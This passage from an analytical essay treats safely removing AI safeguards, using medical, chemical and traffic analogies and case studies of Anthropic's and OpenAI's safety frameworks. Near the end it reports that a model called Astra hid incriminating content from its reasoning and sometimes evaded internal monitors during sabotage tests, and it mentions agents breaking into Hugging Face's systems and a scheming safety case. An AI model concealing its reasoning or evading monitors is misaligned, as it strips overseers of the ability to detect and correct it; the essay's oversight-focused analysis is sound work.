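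Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart disease guidelines into the next edition. The guideline committees kept four fifths of them, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out the remaining 11%. They kept about 90% of the recommendations that rested on several randomised trials, but only 74% of those that rested on expert opinion. Most measures in AI frameworks have no trials behind them, so developers should expect to revise them at least as often. When a committee leaves out a recommendation, doctors can't tell from the omission alone whether the advice was wrong or the committee wanted a shorter document. Readers of AI frameworks have the same problem when a developer deletes a commitment without explanation.

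Some organisations put an expiry date on their guidelines. The German association that registers medical guidelines lets each one stand for at most five years, after which its authors must revise it or let it lapse. An expiry date stops old advice from looking current, but it can also end good advice that nobody had time to renew, just as a sunset clause can end a good law.

A living guideline deals with this by updating each recommendation as soon as important evidence appears. The World Health Organization kept one for COVID-19 treatments. It recommended two antibody treatments for some patients, one in September 2021 and the other in January 2022. In September 2022 it strongly advised against both, because laboratory tests indicated that they no longer worked well against the variants then circulating. But living guidelines need a permanent team to watch the evidence, and few subjects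 attract enough money for that.

Other organisations keep lists of what doctors should not do. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had issued 1,347 "do not do" recommendations by the time of the de-adoption review. Unlike a deletion, a list like this records why a practice was stopped, and it makes it less likely that somebody reintroduces the practice later. But researchers who tracked fertility procedures and caesarean sections for women with hepatitis found that reminders of these recommendations made no difference to what doctors did.

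### Deleting a line and ending a practice

*Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* records that the American associations that had recommended tight blood-sugar control changed their target in 2009, the year of the NICE-SUGAR trial. Patients' blood sugar readings showed that American medicine had not corrected itself within months, though someone who read only the associations' documents would have concluded that it had.

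A company can delete a measure from its policy without ending the practice, and vice versa. OpenAI deleted its nuclear thresholds but kept training its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons. Anthropic still promised a sixfold safety buffer in its policy while the buffer had no real effect on its tests in one domain.

Some safety measures are harder to stop using than others. A developer can remove a filter from every conversation at once, as a manufacturer can withdraw a drug. Tests, reviews and ways of handling alerts depend on many people's habits, so they are harder to stop, as blood-sugar targets are in medicine. Staff may keep running a retired test because it is in a script or checklist, or because a manager still asks for the score.

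Audit with feedback would suit these measures well. After retiring a test, a developer could count how often teams still ran it over the next few months and show each team its own figure. It could also remove the test from its standard evaluation scripts, so that anyone who wanted to keep using it would have to add it back. It would also be worth counting how often staff follow the measures that remain in the framework, to find any they have quietly stopped following.

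## How can a measure be removed without raising risk?

Since 1992, American employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals have had to assess changes to their equipment or procedures before making them. This duty comes from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Engineers call the practice management of change, and it covers removing a device as well as adding one. Under the rule, whose wording is reproduced in a US Department of Energy handbook (2004), the employer must first address the change's technical basis, its impact on safety and health, the operating procedures that have to change with it, the time it needs, and who must authorise it.

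The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as a new valve built to the same specification as the old one. A retrained AI filter would hardly qualify, because it blocks a different set of requests even if its average score stays the same.

The rule requires employers to consider the effect on safety but does not specify how to measure it. Working out how to measure that effect is the hardest part for AI safeguards. The procedure below combines management of change with methods from drug trials, traffic engineering and research on safety cases. None of its sources contains all seven steps.

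1. State what the measure was for.
2. Find what depends on it.
3. Measure what it adds to the other measures.
4. Compare the system with and without it, using a margin fixed in advance.
5. Remove it in stages.
6. Fix a trigger for restoring it.
7. Record the evidence.

### Purpose and dependencies

A developer can't give a technical basis for removing a filter without knowing what the filter was supposed to stop. OpenAI could record this in its Safeguards Reports, which already match each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. The recorded purpose has to be specific enough to test, such as "stop pathogen requests disguised as fiction" rather than "reduce misuse."

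A safeguard may also support other safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant whose classifiers block harmful requests and log them. The developer suspends and eventually bans users who keep making suspicious requests. It also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours, partly on jailbreaks that the output classifier has identified. If the developer removed the output classifier, it would lose some of the evidence for its bans and some of its training data. Counting only blocked requests would not reveal either loss.

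Engineers in other industries trace such connections with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a safety case as interdependent requirements, arguments, evidence and context, so a change to one part can affect others. It divides updates into two phases. In the damage phase, engineers mark every claim that relied on the changed item, then every claim that relied on those. In the recovery phase, they repair the argument. A repair can damage another part, so they may have to repeat the process several times.

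A safety case can also fail even if nobody changes the system. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety argument assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer, but a driver who hears it too often may learn to cancel it by reflex. Removing an alarm that sounds too often could therefore make the remaining ones more effective. A developer would overlook this benefit if it examined each alarm separately.

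### Two filters

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an old filter and a new one on the same 10,000 harmful test requests.

| | Old filter stops | Old filter misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New filter stops | 3,950 | 5,750 | 9,700 |
| New filter misses | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Together the filters stop 9,750 requests, or 97.5%. Without the old filter, the share falls to 97.0%. The number of requests that get through, which matters most for safety, rises by a fifth, from 250 to 300. An attacker who picked requests at random from this set would need about 40 attempts per success against both filters and about 33 against the new one alone.

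The old filter's score is a poor guide to its value. It stops 40% of all the requests, so it would catch 120 of the 300 that the new filter misses if the two failed independently. It catches only 50, which means the filters share many weaknesses.

The developer should read those 50 requests before deciding anything. They might be a mixture of odd cases, or 45 of them might be in one language that the new filter handles badly. In the second case, an attacker could send every request in that language once the old filter was gone, so the average of 0.5% badly understates the old filter's value. The developer could then retrain the new filter on similar requests and test it on fresh ones, since a filter will probably do well on examples it was trained on. If the new filter now catches nearly everything the old one does, the developer can remove the old filter with little added risk.

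If retraining doesn't work, the developer has to weigh the harmful requests that only the old filter catches against the harmless ones that only it blocks. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the old filter alone blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Removing it would let through about 1,000 more harmless requests a day and one more harmful request every two days, so the old filter blocks about 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one that it alone stops. That ratio is hard to justify for stopping insults, but it may be justified for stopping help with a pandemic pathogen. Even then, the developer could send the requests that the old filter flags to a larger classifier for a second check instead of blocking them outright.

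This sum depends on how many harmful requests people really send and whether they resemble the test requests, and the developer can't learn either from the test. The estimate of wrongly blocked requests is more reliable, because staff can check a sample of ordinary traffic. The developer should be careful not to let wrongly blocked requests outweigh the measure's benefit merely because the benefit is harder to measure.

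### When the old filter catches nothing new

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the old filter catches nothing that the new one misses. The old filter may still catch things the new one misses at some low rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no such catches in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

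The rule is popular in medicine, where a surgeon may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of his patients has yet had a certain complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. The developer would need 30,000 independent tests to bring the bound down to 0.01%.

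Few sets of tests are independent, however. The 3,000 requests might consist of 30 attack methods with 100 variations of each, and if a filter stops one variation it will probably stop many of the others. A standard correction gives the number of independent tests that the set is really worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of variations per method, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is only 0.2, the 3,000 tests provide as much information as about 144 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If all variations of a method give the same result, the tests provide as much information as 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

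Attackers who adapt weaken the bound, because the rule of three applies only to requests that resemble the tests. Once the old filter is gone, somebody may find a kind of request that only that filter would have stopped, use it every time and tell others about it. A type too rare to appear in 3,000 tests could then make up most of the attacks. No formula corrects for this, and running more tests of the same sort would not help much. It would be better to tell a red team which filter was removed and pay it to look for requests that now get through.

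The bound can also mislead a developer who treats it as an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that 95% bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend using all the available information, including what was known before the test. For example, a filter with no unique catches in 300 tests has a bound of 1%, while one with none in 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%. A developer that ranked its filters by these bounds would tend to keep the ones it had tested least. Prior knowledge can also be a reason to keep a filter. If staff know that only the old filter can read a certain encoding, tests that never used that encoding don't show that the filter is safe to remove.

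### Stopping a heart drug

Doctors have long prescribed beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to people who have had a heart attack. Treatment has since improved so much that many of these patients may no longer need them. To find out whether patients can stop, researchers use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether stopping is worse than continuing by more than a margin fixed in advance. They calculate the difference in outcomes between patients who stop and patients who continue, with a 95% confidence interval. Stopping meets the test only if even the worst end of that interval is within the margin.

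*Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (2024) reports ABYSS, a French trial in which the typical patient was about three years past a heart attack. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports SMART-DECISION, a later South Korean trial whose patients had taken beta-blockers for at least a year.

| | ABYSS | SMART-DECISION |
| --- | --- | --- |
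| Patients | 3,698 | 2,540 |
| Events counted | Death, heart attack, stroke or any cardiovascular hospital admission | Death, heart attack or admission for heart failure |
| Patients with an event after stopping | 23.8% | 7.2% within four years |
| Patients with an event while continuing | 21.1% | 9.0% within four years |
| Margin | 3 percentage points | 1.4 times the event rate |
| Result (95% margin of error) | 2.8 points more (just above 0 to 5.5) | 0.80 times the rate (0.57 to 1.13) |
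| Non-inferior? | Not shown | Yes |

In ABYSS, the measured difference was just inside the margin the researchers had agreed to accept. Stopping still failed the test because the true difference could have been as large as 5.5 points, nearly twice that margin. The European Society of Cardiology announced that the safety of stopping "could not be shown" (ESC, 2024).

*Beta-Blocker Therapy After Myocardial Infarction*, a review, stresses that the trial's conclusions concern whether stopping met the margin, not whether it made patients worse. The margin of error just excludes zero, so there is some sign of harm. But the groups had similar numbers of deaths, heart attacks and strokes, according to *Impact of left ventricular ejection fraction on the effect of beta-blocker therapy*, and the difference came from hospital admissions. The American College of Cardiology (2024) reports cardiovascular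 admission rates of 18.9% after stopping and 16.6% with the drug. Patients and doctors knew who had stopped, which may have made hospital admission for chest pain more likely. Still, stopping did not improve quality of life, so patients had little to gain from taking even a small risk.

SMART-DECISION's results are more encouraging for patients who want to stop, but ACC's *SMART-DECISION* (2026) describes its patients as stable and low-risk. The Korean trial also used a looser non-inferiority margin than ABYSS did. In ABYSS, the event rate was 1.16 times as high after stopping, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.33. ABYSS would have passed under the Korean margin of 1.4, even though its result suggests that patients who stopped did slightly worse. The Korean researchers might have chosen a different margin for ABYSS's longer list of events, but the comparison shows how much a verdict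 of "non-inferior" depends on the margin.

### No proven benefit

Other trials compared starting beta-blockers soon after a heart attack with not taking them. One, REDUCE-AMI, followed 5,020 patients whose hearts still pumped normally. In the drug group, 7.9% died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of the others, according to *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024*. The ratio was 0.96, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.16. The trial therefore found no proven benefit, but it couldn't show that patients could safely do without the drug, because the drug could still have been preventing about a fifth of these events.

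A later trial, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, supported this caution. Patients who took beta-blockers had a lower combined rate of death and major cardiovascular events than patients who did not, according to ACC's *To β or Not to β* (2026). The trial included people whose hearts pumped somewhat less well, and *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, another review, reports that the benefit was more evident among them. Dose does not easily explain why the result differed from REDUCE-AMI's, because most patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK took a lower dose than those in REDUCE-AMI.

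Stopping a drug may also have different effects from never starting it, because the body has adjusted to it. Staff and software adjust to a safeguard in much the same way, so testing a new product without a filter shows a developer only part of what would happen if it removed the filter from an existing product.

Before removing an AI safeguard, a developer needs evidence that rules out an unacceptable loss of protection, and a small test can't provide it. If the developer in the earlier example had used only 200 harmful requests, it would have expected five misses with both filters and six with the new one alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

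### Choosing a margin for a safeguard

The two-filter example shows how a developer could get the answer it wants by choosing the margin after seeing the results. If the developer will accept a fall of one percentage point in the share of attacks stopped, removal passes, because the loss is 0.5 points and probably no more than 0.7. If it will accept a 10% rise in the number of misses, removal fails, because misses rise by 20%. For severe harms, the margin on misses makes more sense. In either case, the developer should write the margin down before anyone sees the results.

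*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes non-inferiority tests for AI systems that have no absolute standard to meet. It illustrates the method with a government office that replaced one of two human reviewers of bids with an AI model. In 200 synthetic cases, pairs with the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and human pairs 3.0%. The limit was 5%, so the AI pairs could have passed even if they were inconsistent two thirds more often than human pairs. That may be tolerable for bids, which a person still reviews, but a similar margin would be far too generous for a filter against biological weapons.

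For updates to a system, Lee and colleagues suggest a weaker test, which the new version passes if it shows "no statistically significant degradation". A developer could pass this test by collecting very little data. Lee and colleagues also ask that safety indicators stay within bounds declared in advance, which is better protection.

Even a strict margin can let safety decline over time. If a developer removes five measures in turn and each removal raises misses by 10%, misses rise by 61% in total. The developer can avoid this by comparing every new arrangement with a fixed baseline instead of with the previous one. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation sets such a baseline.

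Matched red teams, one facing the filter and one not, can measure how much harder the filter makes an attacker's work, which a fixed set of requests can't. Clymer and colleagues would record how many harmful requests each tester gets answered over time. They would then combine this with estimates of how long a novice would keep trying, to work out how much harm the safeguards prevent. Those estimates come from surveys of experts and are rather uncertain, but the method does distinguish a filter that delays attackers by ten minutes from one that delays them by ten weeks.

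One safeguard can interfere with the test of another. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest switching off account bans during the main test. Testers still learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty based on how long a separate team needs to get round a ban.

### Removing it in stages

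Traffic engineers have a standard way to remove a safety device that people have come to rely on. FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2009), the American federal guide to road signs and signals, starts with an engineering study of whether an intersection still needs its traffic lights. If the lights are no longer needed, engineers decide what should control the traffic instead, clear anything that blocks drivers' view, and tell the public. They then cover the lights or set them to flash for at least 90 days, with stop signs or another control in place. They remove the lights only if data collected during that time confirm that the intersection doesn't need them. The poles, cables and control cabinet may stay.

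Texas removes traffic signals more slowly. TxDOT's *Removal of Traffic Signals* advises flashing the lights for an extended period, then turning the signal off and using stop signs for another, before taking down the poles. It also warns that an intersection with too few crashes or delays to justify a signal may have enough of them once the signal is gone. The signal may be why the intersection looks safe. Similarly, a filter could look unnecessary because it deters attackers.

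Removal can also improve safety. *Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia* (Persaud, Hauer and colleagues, 1997) found 24% fewer angle and turning crashes after the city replaced unneeded signals on one-way streets with stop signs. The study estimated how many crashes the intersections would have had with their signals still in place, using similar intersections that kept theirs. A simple before-and-after comparison can easily mislead because crash counts vary by chance. If a city removes signals after a few years with unusually few crashes, crashes will probably rise again whether or not the removal does any harm. Similarly, incidents could rise after an AI developer retires a filter following a quarter with unusually few of them, even if the removal does no harm.

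A developer removing an AI filter could first leave it on and log every request that it alone blocks. This keeps protection the same and shows what the filter adds in real use. Next, the developer could let the filter record what it would have blocked without blocking it, starting with products where a miss would do little damage. The developer would switch the filter off everywhere only after these stages, and would keep a working copy for some time afterward.

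A trial period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, 90 days without an incident are still compatible with an average of one incident every 30 days. The trial can reveal frequent problems, such as a surge in jailbreaks, but it provides almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade.

### When to put it back

Before removing a measure, the developer should decide what would make it restore the measure. Otherwise the people who approved the removal will have to judge whether they made a mistake, and they may be hard to convince. The trigger could be a set number of successful attacks of the kind the measure used to stop, or a red team managing to exploit the gap.

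The trigger has to come early enough for the developer to fix the problem in time. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer needs a month to notice and correct a rising risk, so their developer acts on a forecast of the risk one month ahead. If the risk could double in that month, the developer has to act when it reaches half the acceptable level. Like Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer, this approach works only if the developer can predict how fast the risk will grow.

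Keeping a copy of a filter isn't enough to ensure that it can be restored, because the developer may have changed its models since and the old filter may not work with them. An occasional drill, in which staff switch the filter back on and time how long it takes, would show whether the plan is still realistic. Some retirements can't be reversed. If a developer decides that it no longer needs to protect a model's weights and publishes them, it can't recover them, so it would need much stronger evidence before publishing them.

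### Keeping the record up to date

Earlier test results may no longer apply once a measure is removed. If red-teamers failed to break a system with two filters, that result is not good evidence about the same system with one. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, would keep a register that ties each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it, including the model, tools, permissions and monitoring. Each entry also has an owner and a review date, and may have an expiry date. For claims with serious consequences, the entry must also list the events that would invalidate the evidence.

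Under *R-BED*, a major change to a component by default invalidates the evidence that depends critically on it. If the component was relevant but not critical, staff repeat the test, and if it was peripheral, a person checks whether the evidence still holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) takes a similar approach to autonomous systems, sorting the claims in a safety case into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change. Software can help update low-stakes claims, while people handle the important ones.

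Working out which parts of a safety case a removal affects is difficult in practice. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of existing methods, found that companies still update their safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. It also found that the methods researchers have proposed tend to mark too much of the safety case as affected. This is safer than marking too little, but if every small removal appears to undermine much of the safety case, staff will be tempted to leave useless measures in place or skip the analysis.

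Safety cases are harder to keep up to date for AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still listed when and how developers should update a safety case after release as a subject for research. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system and changes that people manage. An AI system may change through new prompts, tools, models or code it has written itself, perhaps too fast for anyone to update the argument by hand.

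A safety case can fail to say when it would stop being valid. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders that took about four person-months. The reviewers recommended that a safety case state and justify how long it stays valid. They also wanted this one to say what behaviour would make it invalid, because some of the abilities that would undermine it, such as awareness of its situation, also make a model more useful, so the company would be working to develop them.

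A developer that had relied on such an argument to drop a safeguard would need to know when the argument no longer held. For the old filter in the example, a useful record would include the filter's purpose, the 50 requests that it alone stopped, the margin and the date staff set it, the model and filter versions tested, the trigger for restoring the filter, and the person who approved its removal. If a new model later proved more capable of helping with a weapon, staff could look up why the filter was removed and repeat the comparison.

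## When is a removal a weakening?

A developer's staff can test a system with and without a filter, but outsiders usually have only the old and new policies, the developer's explanation and the dates. They can still ask five questions about a removal. These questions are this reference's own test, not an established standard.

1. What evidence concerns the measure itself?
2. Does the threat remain?
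3. What replaces the measure, and did anyone compare the two?
4. Did the change come just before the measure would have bound the developer?
5. Who approved the change, and did the developer disclose it?

Evidence about a measure itself comes from testing or using it. High costs and careless rivals may be good reasons to end a measure, but they are not evidence that it fails. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its framework without citing any measurement of how persuasive its models were.

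Developers learn most about a rule when it is about to apply, so a late change can be an honest correction. But that is also when they gain most from changing it. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first released a model under that standard. Such timing is a reason to ask for better evidence, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

Removing a measure weakens a framework if the threat remains and the developer now promises less protection against it. The removal may still be the right decision, for instance if nobody could have kept the old promise.

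One small retirement by OpenAI does well on most of these questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for its Astra model, explains why the company dropped two tests of biological design. In one test, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that exactly one would, but some interim versions worked this out from a label in the test's software. The other test scored DNA designs by a separate AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

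These are faults in the tests themselves. OpenAI replaced the tests with three based on unpublished laboratory data and ran both sets on the same model, Astra. On the old tests, Astra scored 0% for protein, against a warning level of 30%, and about 11% for DNA, against a warning level of 90%. It also fell short of the warning level on all three new tests, so the switch didn't let OpenAI avoid stricter safeguards. But the new warning levels are preliminary, and OpenAI set them itself, so it is hard to tell whether they are as demanding as the old ones.

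### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic used to promise not to train or release dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Williams and Freund describe the main changes.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
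| Pausing | An implied commitment to pause if safeguards fell short | No such commitment |
| AI Safety Levels | Escalating levels, with safeguards set for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards set only for the next level of ability |
| Security against state attackers | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A promised case that risks were acceptable | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" |
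| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Regular Risk Reports on overall risk, and a Roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy set goals Anthropic could not reach in time. People inside the company generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security so quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. The distant goal also failed to create urgency. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't take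 effect soon. ASL-3, which was demanding but achievable, had motivated people much better.

Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would probably achieve little. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this uncertain position. A company that paused then would be asking others to stop without being able to show them a clear danger, and they might think it was raising a false alarm. He accepts that a pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but doesn't want to commit Anthropic to one in advance. He adds that the threat of a forced pause put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

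Some of the harshest critics agree that the old policy was unworkable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes his complaint that the company broke a promise it had benefited from. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Habryka thinks such assurances made working at Anthropic more acceptable and quietened people who objected to its work.

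Mowshowitz argues that version 3.0 goes further than the escape clause in the old policy. That clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Now Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first. Mowshowitz expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he thinks is much better than rewriting the rule just before a release. He has also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

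Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and he thinks that treating every loosening as dishonourable will make companies afraid to admit mistakes. He would rather people judged each change on its merits. Habryka replies that people who had predicted a revision were often dismissed and insulted, whatever the policy's text allowed. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defends the new policy as an attempt to find which firm commitments do the most good in a worse political climate than the company had expected. Habryka supports that aim, but says a commitment isn't firm if the company is only trying it out.

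The two sides are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky makes a good case that the old policy needed to change, and he largely concedes the critics' well-argued point that Anthropic let people rely on it too heavily. They disagree more directly about whether a company should face consequences for breaking a promise it was right to break. The critics seem right that it should, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's next promise if it could drop the last one without consequences.

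Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They considered two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, and so fallen behind, or it could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if those were more effective and cost about the same.

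Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Under the new policy, the company could publish a report concluding that the risk is too high and release the model anyway, and they doubt that this would alarm the world as much as a pause. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest commitments it could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum spending on its Roadmap or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

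The answers to the five questions are mixed. Most of the evidence about the old commitment comes from one insider's account, according to which the commitment drove the work on ASL-3 but did little for the levels above. The threat remains, and Anthropic's leaders expected more dangerous models soon. Risk Reports disclose a danger but, unlike a pause, don't stop the developer from adding to it, and nobody has compared the two measures.

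Anthropic made the change before any model required it, but after the commitment had begun to look burdensome. Its rules required the board to approve the change. Anthropic explained the main changes at length, but not the removal of nuclear risk from the framework. Version 3.0 weakened what Anthropic promises to do about future models and left its protections for current models in place. That was probably better than retaining a promise it did not intend to honour.

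### The ASL-4 tests

Anthropic had promised to define each level's tests in advance, and the next tests due were those for ASL-4. In the exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Hubinger defended the policy by citing this promise, describing it as a commitment to develop conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3. Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, without having published the ASL-4 tests. Critics reported that year that Anthropic had abandoned the promise without clear public notice.

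Anthropic had recorded the change and its reason in the policy's changelog, but not on its updates page. Most readers would have missed the change, as the critics said, but a claim that Anthropic hid it completely would be wrong.

Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in groups that match its levels. That is a fair criticism of grouping tests by level, but Anthropic could have dropped the grouping and still promised to have a test ready for each dangerous ability before a model was likely to reach it. The threshold reviews it promised instead do not guarantee that. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards, so it evidently had some way to assess the model, but outsiders couldn't compare that assessment with tests Anthropic had set beforehand.

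This was a smaller change than dropping the pause, but it is harder to excuse. Anthropic did not need help from its rivals or a government to write tests, and writing them would not have put it far behind. The change also came just before the promise would have applied. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 safeguards either, and that version 3.0 no longer refers to them.

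### OpenAI's halt rule and Astra

At least on paper, OpenAI has kept its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The rule does not require OpenAI to publish the standard.

The first real case under the rule came in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved in that incident.

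| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or did | Work on Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused wherever it did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Said that it would revise its framework | Partly running; many tasks and the largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Decided that the large run met its new requirements | Large run restarted |
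| 1 September | Judged Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | Some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra | In public use, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development, but OpenAI did not stop all work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on the first day that OpenAI would follow the framework by slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the internal activities that fell short of its stricter controls. OpenAI said that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements by 18 August.

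OpenAI can defend this on the wording of the rule, which applies once a model has reached the Critical level. Until 1 September, the company said only that Astra might have reached it. On that day it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it was never publicly preparing safeguards for a model it had already declared Critical. But Astra did not become dangerous on the day OpenAI made its finding. If a halt begins only with a formal finding, a developer can keep working until it is ready to make one. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided this problem by counting a model as over a threshold if the company couldn't show that it was below. Under that rule, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August.

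OpenAI had once expected to revise its framework by the time it released Astra, but apparently it had not. The revision was still in progress on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. When OpenAI judged Astra two weeks later, its mention of the Preparedness Framework linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

OpenAI may not have broken the rule, since it may have specified a Critical standard internally. OpenAI says that a confidential Safeguards Report informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The report contains details that could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold parts of it. But OpenAI could have published the standard in general terms, along with its adoption date, so that outsiders could check whether development resumed too early.

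The public evidence on the safeguards is fairly strong in places. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have had to get past separate filters. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, but the monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the system steps in.

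Monitoring also became less reliable in one respect just as OpenAI came to depend on it more. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Other tests suggest that Astra is less inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI is therefore relying more on the model to behave well.

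The case also tests Karnofsky's worry that a strict rule will discourage a company from admitting that a model is dangerous. OpenAI made the finding even though some of the outside evidence was ambiguous. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw it solve 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser without human guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI could probably have argued that this fell short of the Critical level, which requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, but it chose not to. Still, by the time OpenAI made the finding, it had its safeguards ready and no longer expected to stop work, so it had much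 less to lose.

On the five questions, the strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it slowed down, and it reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It has given no evidence that halting is useless, and the threat the rule addresses had just become more serious. OpenAI replaced a full halt with new safeguards and tested many of them. But its own leadership decided what the rule required when the rule first applied, and didn't publish the standard. OpenAI served much of the rule's purpose, but outsiders can't confirm that it met the rule's condition. If the revised framework drops the halt requirement or makes it easier to satisfy, Astra's release will not be evidence that the halt was unnecessary, because nobody knows what a full halt would have prevented.

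### When rivals have weaker safeguards

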